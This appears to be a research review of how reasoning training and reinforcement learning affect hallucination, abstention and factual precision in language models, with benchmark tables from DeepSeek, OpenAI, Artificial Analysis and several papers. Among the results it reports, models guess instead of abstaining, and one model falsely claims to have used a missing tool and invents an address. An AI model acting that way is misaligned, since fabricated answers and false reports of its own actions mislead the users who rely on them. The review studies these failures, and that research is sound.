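DeepSeek-AI tested its models on SimpleQA and a similar Chinese test after each stage of training. In at least one case, reinforcement learning alone did not harm factual accuracy.

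| Model | How DeepSeek-AI made it | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | V3-Base with ordinary post-training | 24.9% | 68.0% |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base with reinforcement learning only | 30.3% | 66.4% |
| R1-Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on a small set of example chains of thought | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| R1-Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on a mix of reasoning and other tasks | 24.9% | 66.9% |
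| R1 | R1-Dev3 with a second round of reinforcement learning | 30.1% | 63.7% |

R1-Zero had no fine-tuning and has the highest SimpleQA score in the table. It is also far larger than the models that lost accuracy in the study by Yao and colleagues, so that loss may be specific to small models or particular training runs.

The cleanest comparisons here are Dev1 with Dev2 and Dev3 with R1, because each pair is the same model before and after reinforcement learning. SimpleQA accuracy rose by 10 points in the first pair and 5 in the second. Training mostly on mathematics, code and logic is unlikely to add facts, so it either made stored facts easier to reach or made the model answer questions it had been declining. An outcome reward encourages both, and DeepSeek-AI reports only the share of correct answers, so the table can't separate the two effects.

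On the Chinese test, the second round of reinforcement learning lowered accuracy by three points, and R1 scored four points below V3. That round also rewarded harmless answers, which could have made the model decline more questions, though this is a guess.

V3 is an imperfect baseline for R1 because both were built from V3-Base, so the difference between them reflects all the post-training each model received. Still, R1's gain over V3 on SimpleQA looks solid. DeepSeek-AI found a gain of 5.2 points, and Yao and colleagues found 4.7 using a different grader.

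### Tests that found more hallucination

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. They compared six pairs of models and found that reasoning training sharply increased hallucination, including from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. They used three tests:

- **TruthfulQA** has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the purpose judges whether each answer is truthful.
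- **HalluQA** has 450 questions in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the judge.
- **HaluEval** has 10,000 questions in the part used here. Each comes with two candidate answers, and the model has to pick the correct one.

The table gives the share of truthful or correct responses (higher is better) for pairs in which both models have published scores. It includes OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which were not among the six.

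| Pair | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

Different measures can explain part of the disagreement over R1. TruthfulQA counts a refusal to comment as truthful, so when a model replaces abstentions with wrong answers, its TruthfulQA score falls but its accuracy doesn't change. Suppose that on 100 questions, one model gets 24 right and 46 wrong and abstains on 30, and its successor gets 29 right and 61 wrong and abstains on 10. Accuracy rises from 24% to 29%, but the share of responses without a false claim falls from 54% to 39%. R1 could have improved on SimpleQA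 and got worse on TruthfulQA just by answering more often.

That explanation doesn't work for HaluEval, where a model has to choose between two answers and gains nothing by abstaining. R1 did little better than chance there. HaluEval also tests something other than recall, since the model has to reject a plausible false answer it is shown. R1's reasoning may have led it to choose the false answer.

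Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases in which V3 was right and R1 was wrong, and in most of them R1's reasoning contained a mistake. The next most common problem was correct reasoning followed by the wrong answer. In other cases, the reasoning reached the right answer and then continued past it. A sample of only R1's failures can't show how often its reasoning corrected an error by V3.

The scores of the small distilled models are hard to interpret. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random choice would give 50%. A model could score below chance by consistently preferring the more plausible false answer, but a score this low suggests that many responses contained no usable choice. Li and Ng asked the models to put their final answer between special markers, and they mention incomplete outputs as one source of error.

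They also ran every baseline at a sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, of 1.0. DeepSeek-AI used 0.6 in its own tests, as did Yao and colleagues for R1 and the models distilled from it. More randomness probably harms a long chain of thought more than it harms a short answer.

The baselines for these small models are also doubtful. DeepSeek-AI built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, rather than the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of the apparent loss may therefore have happened before reasoning training.

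Li and Ng blame reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. They argue, among other things, that a model which always gives the same wrong answer earns no reward and so gets no signal to change. This explains why reinforcement learning may leave a confident error in place, but not why it would add new ones. Also, four of their six reasoning models were distilled, meaning DeepSeek-AI trained them only on R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning of their own.

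In the OpenAI pair, by contrast, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, although only the HaluEval gap is clearly too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's own figures for the two models agree with this. If reasoning training always increased hallucination, o1 should have done worse. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two studies and leaves open whether the combined recipe increases hallucination.

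### Precision and detail in long answers

Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts that call for long answers, such as biographies and explanations. They measured precision and detail level with VeriScore, which automatically checks each claim against search results. The averages are below, with a rough estimate of unsupported claims calculated from the published figures for each set.

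| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | about 20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | about 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | about 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | about 32 |

The estimates are probably somewhat high. Chen and colleagues counted unsupported claims for only one untrained baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same calculation gives a figure about a fifth too large for that model.

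QwQ-32B made more supported claims than Qwen 2.5 but also more unsupported ones, a pattern OpenAI also described for o3. QwQ-32B made about 28 more claims per answer, and only about one in five of these extra claims had support. By comparison, about 41% of o3's extra answers on PersonQA were right.

The trade also depended on the subject. On LongFact, a set of prompts about specific objects and concepts, QwQ's supported claims rose from 33.8 to 42.8. On biographies, supported claims rose only from 10.1 to 10.7, while precision fell from 26.5% to 15.5%. On Factory-Hard, the hardest set, supported claims barely changed (8.9 to 8.8) and precision fell from 22.6% to 13.9%. On these last two sets, where few of Qwen 2.5's claims were supported, QwQ wrote far more but added almost nothing that VeriScore could confirm. One would expect this if reasoning training made the model more likely to make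 claims but didn't teach it more facts.

DeepSeek-R1 had lower precision and fewer supported claims than V3 on all six sets, so it did not trade one for the other. Of the four patterns, this looks like lost knowledge, but R1's gain on SimpleQA makes a general loss of facts unlikely. The model can use its chain of thought to focus on a single fact when a question asks for one, but it can hardly do this for each of 60 claims in an essay, so it may write most of them without checking. The two models also differ in style, and a model that devotes more of its answer to interpretation or advice will make fewer checkable claims.

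These results depend on automatic grading, which Chen and colleagues did not validate with human graders. QwQ goes into more detail, so some of its unsupported claims may have been true but obscure, which could exaggerate its fall in precision. This explanation fits R1 less well, because R1 also made fewer supported claims.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the answers for general quality. It chose QwQ's answers over Qwen 2.5's in 68% of comparisons and R1's over V3's in 55%. On Factory-Hard, it chose QwQ's answers in 76% of comparisons, although only about one in seven of the claims in those answers was supported. Developers who reward a model for answers that such a judge rates highly may unintentionally encourage extra claims.

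Chen and colleagues suspect that the models lost precision because their reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics and code. In their experiment, training with a factuality reward raised both precision and detail, so learning to reason does not have to reduce precision.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions. Some of the tasks lacked information needed to answer them, so the right response was to abstain. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, mostly because of four of the six. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, and they probably wrote longer chains of thought when they should have abstained. This supports the idea that reasoning training makes models more inclined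 to answer, but noticing that a problem is incomplete is a different skill from recognizing that one doesn't remember a fact.

Many newer open models combine a thinking and a non-thinking mode in one set of weights, so there is no separate baseline model to compare them with. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) instead compared the two modes of Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, question by question. Thinking corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones. It can therefore introduce a number of new errors even when it produces a net gain, like the four points that Yao and colleagues found for Qwen3-32B.

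Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 13 models that can run with thinking on or off. They wrote 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date in March 2025, and checked that earlier pages of its wiki didn't answer them. A model without newer knowledge should admit that it doesn't know. When the models had no documents to consult, turning thinking on lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly.

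The lost abstentions most often became denials that the thing asked about existed. In one example, the models could also see older wiki pages and were asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B said that the item is not recognised in the game, so it would provide none. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model couldn't know that nobody had added the item. They report that the finding about thinking changes if such denials count as abstentions, so the finding doesn't show that thinking made the models invent more answers.

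The same habit would look like a strength on PhantomBench, where the terms are made up and a denial is correct. Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models often abstained no more than smaller general-purpose models on this benchmark. But they tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B without the Qwen2.5-32B model it was built from, and gpt-oss-20b only at different levels of reasoning, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning training from other differences between models.

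In the artificial worlds of *HalluWorld*, where the prompt supplies the facts, thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what was directly observable from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the same way. A model can answer a question about an observation by rereading the prompt, but for a question about consequences it has to work out what would happen, and a longer chain of thought leaves more room for mistakes.

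## Training experiments on guessing and abstaining

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training, so some researchers have trained models themselves and tested them before and after, or tested checkpoints that a developer saved between training stages. Most of these experiments use unanswerable questions. Any attempt to answer one is wrong, however much the model knows, so the attempt rate measures the model's tendency to guess.

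### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics competition problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But every problem had a solution, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

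The researchers then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems from UMWP, 246 competition problems with an essential detail missing or altered, and 1,032 general questions from SelfAware, such as "where are all aliens located?" Training reduced refusals for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The final refusal rate was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and set.

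However, the models already attempted most of the unanswerable questions before training, refusing between 0% and 20% of them on average. Also, only the exact words "I don't know." in the answer box counted as a refusal, so a response that called the problem unsolvable in other words counted as a guess. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a change in how the models phrased their refusals.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

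In further runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the full reward for refusing them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the changes sound.

In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version omits the starting number. A model with the standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37, which is only one of the possibilities. After training on the mixture, the same model concluded that there wasn't enough information and answered "I don't know".

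The table compares the standard training to the 10% mixture. The last column is a simple average of accuracy on five sets of solvable mathematics problems.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, altered competition problems | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
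| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The three larger models ended up far more cautious than before any reinforcement learning, with a loss of two to four points of accuracy. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also lowered accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, Llama's accuracy was about 25%, compared with 36% when none were.

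The SelfAware results seem the most relevant to factual questions, since the models learned to refuse SelfAware's questions after training only on mathematics. But Shi and colleagues did not test the models on factual questions that have answers. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% refusal rate doesn't show that it learned which facts it knows, and it could have lost a great deal of recall.

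Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also rewarded a model for naming the missing information. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model abstained better on unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones.

### A penalty that the model outgrew

A developer could instead deduct points for wrong answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes such an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed penalty. Before training, 70.1% of the model's attempts at a sample of the training problems were correct. At that accuracy, the break-even penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

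With penalties below 2.34, the trained models abstained on 1% to 3% of problems, compared with 2% before training, as expected from the scoring argument. But a model with a penalty 25% above this break-even value still answered 94% of the problems. At that penalty, an answer is worthwhile only if it has at least a 74.5% chance of being right. Training raised the model's accuracy above this level within 40 steps, after which answering scored better on average than abstaining.

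A model that becomes more accurate through training should answer more often, so a high attempt rate after training is not always a fault. This is a weaker explanation for high attempt rates on factual questions, because training on mathematics is unlikely to teach a model new facts.

### Abstention at successive stages of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or leave out a detail, some have no agreed answer, and some have answers that changed after the models' training. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, which includes asking for clarification or pointing out the problem. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

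The benchmark covers Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so the models can be compared before and after reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Correct abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Correct abstention, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
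| After training on human-preference data | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check lowered correct abstention by only one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a degradation, but it is small compared with the gains from the previous stage, and errors by the judge could account for it. Abstention improved overall, but the models became worse at abstaining on questions with missing context, mostly during fine-tuning on examples.

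The training data may explain the contrast with Shi and colleagues' models, which almost entirely stopped refusing. Tülu's earlier training stages included examples from CoCoNot, a dataset about when not to comply with a request, and parts of CoCoNot are also in the benchmark. Shi and colleagues' reinforcement learning used only mathematics, and two of their three test sets were also mathematical. It seems that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can eliminate abstention but doesn't necessarily do so.

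### Fine-tuning on chains of thought

Fine-tuning for reasoning had a much larger effect. R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained correctly on 46% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model it was built from. For s1.1-32B, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the rate was 43%, compared with 71% for the original. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by three percentage points in one pair and five in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop in abstention of 24%, by which they mean percentage points. In relative terms, the reasoning models made about 30% and 39% fewer correct abstentions than their baselines.

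Both reasoning models learned by imitating example chains of thought, without reinforcement learning, so a reward that gives nothing for abstaining can't have changed them directly. Such a reward may still have influenced the model that wrote the examples. A simpler explanation is that such examples nearly always end with a definite answer, and the models learned to do the same.

The test procedure may also have encouraged s1.1 to answer rather than object, because the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after its chain of thought. They gave the ordinary models no such cue. They had also validated their judge only on responses from two models without reasoning training.

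The chains of thought often contained doubts that were missing from the final answers. One altered problem was to find how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is three metres above the ground, without being given the ladder's length or any other speed. s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing. It tried lengths of five metres, six metres and 3√2 metres, wrote that it was going in circles, and then chose 6√2 metres per second from the four options. The model had evidence that the question was faulty, but its training had apparently made it likely to answer anyway, which is close to the effect of a lower answering threshold.

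### More thinking, less abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off s1.1's thinking after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. On four sets of mathematics and science questions, its accuracy on the answerable ones increased as the limit rose. Correct abstention did not improve on altered grade-school problems and declined on UMWP. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed a similar trade-off on harder questions. On easier ones, it usually stopped thinking well before the limit, so raising the limit made little difference.

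OpenAI's o1 did not follow this pattern consistently. On altered graduate-level science questions, it abstained correctly 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, its rates varied by no more than three percentage points. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a clearer decline outside question answering. When given pictures and instructions for a robot, GPT-5.4 models abstained less at higher levels of reasoning.

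These results resemble Zhao and colleagues' findings on factual questions, except that accuracy rose here, as one would expect for problems a model can work out.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a thinking step

None of these experiments separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of reasoning before answering. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *The Reasoning Trap* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on the same tasks with the same rewards and settings. The model had to write out its reasoning before acting in one run and acted directly in the other.

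The study measures invented tool use, not factual claims. The training tasks required the model to call software tools, and the test requests were ones it could not fulfil with the tools it had. In 296 requests, the user named a tool the model did not have, and in another 296, the only available tool was irrelevant. When asked to look up the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a missing tool, the untrained Qwen model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

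| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on training-type tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Hallucination increased much more when the model was required to think, and Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning rather than to reinforcement learning in general. However, the model that thought also learned much more, with its reward rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other model. If hallucination increases with how much a model learns about calling tools, the run without thinking might have caught up after more training. A fairer comparison would test the thinking model when its reward matched the other model's, at 0.28.

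In a separate run, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on grade-school mathematics without tools, and its rate of invented tool use still rose steadily. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to call tools too eagerly. There was no matching run without thinking, so the result can't show whether the reasoning or the reward caused the increase.

They also tried to reduce hallucination in the model that had learned to think and call tools. Explicitly telling it not to use tools that weren't provided lowered its hallucination rate in the no-tool test only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

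### How right answers reinforce false facts

Training could also lower precision by teaching a model its own mistakes. An outcome reward for a right final answer makes the entire response more likely, including any false statements in the chain of thought. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a chain of thought that places Mount Everest in Arizona, gives its height as 3,000 metres, retracts both statements and reaches the correct answer, "Mount Everest". The reward reinforces the false location and height along with the answer. Unlike the false facts that Gekhman and colleagues studied, which accompany wrong answers, these accompany a right answer and do harm later, if the model repeats them.

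Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set came from TriviaQA and the other from QuALITY, which asks about stories and articles that were used in an additional round of pretraining. The models generated eight responses to each question. From a response with a correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini extracted one statement that it had found to be false after checking it against the story or the web. Depending on the model and dataset, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the chains of thought that led to correct answers contained a false statement.

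The researchers turned each false statement *h* into a multiple-choice question with four options, one of which was the false statement itself. They put this question to the model at nine points, from *M*₀, before reinforcement learning, to *M*₈, at the end of one pass through the questions. Let *a*(*M*, *h*) be 1 if the model chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the last checkpoint before the model wrote the statement in training. The memorization score is

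m(h) = [a(Mₚ₊₁, h) + … + a(M₈, h)] / (8 − p) − a(Mₚ, h)

The score is the average rate at which the model chooses a false statement after training reinforces it, minus the result at the checkpoint just before. Suppose a model writes a false statement between checkpoints 5 and 6. If it chooses the statement at checkpoints 6 and 8 but not at 5 or 7, the score is 2/3. A score above zero means the model chose the statement more often after training reinforced it.

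The table gives average scores in percentage points. The last row averages the published scores for the six models.

| Source of the false statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions, right final answer | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Questions not used in training | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| Training questions, wrong final answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Across both datasets, the rate at which the models chose reinforced false statements rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for statements from questions outside the training set. The false statements in the last row also came from the training questions, but they appeared in responses with wrong final answers, so they earned no reward for correctness. The models became slightly less likely to choose most of them. This is good evidence that the reward, and not just writing the statements, caused the increase.

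On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted false statements differed by less than 0.1 points on average. Backtracking helps a model reach the right answer to a mathematics problem, but an outcome reward also reinforces the step the model abandoned. With factual questions, that step can be a false claim.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions, which may follow from the way the training algorithm scales rewards. Suppose *s* is the share of responses in a group that are right, and all the wrong responses earn the same reward. After the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, each right response has a value of

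√((1 − s) / s)

If one response in eight is right, its value is √7, or about 2.6. If seven are right, each of the seven has a value of about 0.38. A false statement is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly in the only correct response to a hard question as in one of the seven correct responses to an easy question.

Other changes to the training did little to prevent this. A penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the QuALITY scores by only about half a point, and a different reinforcement learning algorithm gave similar results. The false statements mostly persisted through a second pass of training.

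### Limits of the multiple-choice test

In another version of the test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one wrong option with "None of the above". After training had reinforced a false statement, the models chose this option 7.23 points less often. The rate barely changed for statements from questions outside the training set. They call this a loss of abstention, but choosing "None of the above" means claiming that the other options are wrong, which is different from admitting that one doesn't know. A model could get worse at one without changing at the other.

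The models also favoured many of the false statements before training reinforced them, choosing them about 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, where random choice would give 25%. Reinforcement therefore strengthened existing errors more than it created new ones.

The researchers checked 200 of the TriviaQA questions and found the true fact among the options in only 39. In the others, a model that chooses the false statement may only be ranking it above three other falsehoods. In the 39 questions with a true option, models chose that option 27 times at the start of training and 15 times at the end, while choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. This shift is worrying, but the sample is very small.

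Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model that chooses a false statement from a list might not state it in an ordinary answer. As a closer approximation, they measured how probable each statement was as a response to its question. The probability rose sharply after reinforcement and stayed higher, while statements from outside the training set showed no similar rise. They did not count how often the trained models produced the false statements in ordinary answers, so the effect on precision remains unknown.

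Over the same pass through the questions, the models also improved at the task they were rewarded for, with average accuracy on new questions rising by about 7 points on QuALITY and 1.7 on TriviaQA. A developer who measured only accuracy would see this improvement and miss the reinforced errors.

### From unanswerable problems to factual questions

The experiments with unanswerable questions show that training can make a model guess more, but they can't show whether the extra guesses would add any recall on questions that have answers. Every guess at an unanswerable question is wrong by design, whereas about 41% of o3's extra answers on PersonQA were right.

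Noticing that a problem is missing a detail is also a different skill from recognising that one doesn't remember a fact, so training on incomplete mathematics problems could improve the first without improving the second. The general habit of giving a definite answer seems most likely to transfer, since Shi and colleagues' models also refused fewer SelfAware questions after training on mathematics alone.

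The reinforcement of false facts directly involves factual claims, but it can happen only if the reinforcement learning includes factual questions. Some developers include them, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3's training did, so this mechanism is only a possible contributor to o3's errors.

Model size may matter too. Yin and colleagues compared reasoning models of different sizes with their ordinary counterparts on the no-tool test. Hallucination rose in all four pairs, but much less in the large models. It rose from 3.4% to 29.4% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 10.8% to 17.6% between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, 3.7% to 6.1% for Qwen3-235B (a difference that could be due to chance), and 1.0% to 4.4% for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Memorization scores showed no such decline with size, though the largest model in the study that measured them had only 30 billion parameters.

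Developers' other choices can outweigh these effects in large models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports how often eight current models abstained on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science when the right answer was among the options. The rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, both from OpenAI. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. Abstention therefore depended far more on the model than on whether the right answer was available, and experiments on a small model trained on mathematics can't show how often a particular large model will abstain.

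## Measurements of deployed models from 2025 to 2026

Most of the training experiments used small open models. Public benchmarks also cover the large models that people use, so they can show whether correct and wrong answers have risen together since o3, but not why.

OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with the later GPT-5-mini, which it calls gpt-5-thinking-mini, suggests that factual precision and recall don't have to rise together. The full figures show how much they can diverge.

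| SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

o4-mini attempted 51 points more of the questions but got only 2 points more right, so its extra answers had a marginal accuracy of about 4%. It scores higher only if a wrong answer costs less than about 0.04 points. Both models had reasoning training, so that alone can't explain why one abstained on half the questions and the other on almost none.

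### How AA-Omniscience works

The broadest set of results comes from AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that Jackson and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote them from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It rewrote or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text, and tested the questions on models from several developers to make sure they were hard.

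The models answer without tools or documents. They are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong.

The main score, called the index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It follows the scheme Wei and colleagues suggested, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. A model that always abstained would score zero. Of the 36 models tested at launch, three scored above zero and 33 scored below. Only one attempted fewer than 65% of the questions, so most models seem to have made little use of the permission to abstain.

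### Converting the published rate into errors

The hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis publishes is the conditional rate, which leaves out the questions a model got right. If *c* is accuracy and *h* is the conditional rate, the error share is

w = h(1 − c)

GPT-5, at its high effort setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its conditional rate), or about 49% of all questions.

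Subtracting the index from accuracy also gives the share of wrong answers. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at its xhigh setting with an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of the questions, so its conditional rate was 37/43, or about 86%.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the conditional rate rose by 5 points, the error share fell by 12 points, and precision rose from 44% to 61%. Anyone who compared only the published rates would conclude that GPT-5.5 hallucinates more, although a user would have seen fewer false answers from it.

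*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, accuracy and hallucination rate could not total more than 100%, but the article gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The model actually gave incorrect answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions.

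The conditional rate can also cause a model's overall score to fall when it answers one more question correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to one minus the conditional rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 36 wrong and abstains on 4. Its conditional rate is 36/40, or 90%. If it then answers one of those four questions correctly, its accuracy rises by 1 point, but its conditional rate rises to 36/39, or 92.3%. The higher accuracy adds 0.10 points to the overall score and the higher conditional rate removes about 0.115, for a net loss of about 0.015 points.

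### Accuracy and errors over a year of releases

The table below lists, in rough order of release, models that Artificial Analysis tested on the original 6,000 questions. Error shares, precision and some conditional rates are calculated from the published figures. The GPT-6 Astra row is an estimate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Conditional rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
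| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 88% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 22% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 24% | 62% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 73% | 74% |
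| GPT-6 Astra (max) | ≈62% | ≈19% | 51% | ≈76% |

Accuracy among the leading models rose by almost 30 points, and their error shares mostly fell. The conditional rate has no clear trend. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest conditional rate in the table but also the lowest precision, because it could answer so few questions correctly that most of its attempts were wrong even though it was cautious.

Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it answered more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that both models had a conditional rate of 88%, meaning they gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions they didn't answer correctly, and that Artificial Analysis saw no change in the tendency to give wrong answers instead of admitting uncertainty. In the November 2025 launch results from Artificial Analysis (2025), Gemini 2.5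 Pro ranked behind Grok 4 and GPT-5 on accuracy, so it got at most about 39% of questions right and at least 53% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers was therefore at least about 13 points lower. Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar improvement on FACTS Parametric, where the error rate fell by 35% between the two models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then reduced errors with almost no change in accuracy. On Artificial Analysis's early 2026 leaderboard, its accuracy was 55% and its error share was 22%, compared with 56% and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a 38-point fall in the conditional rate.

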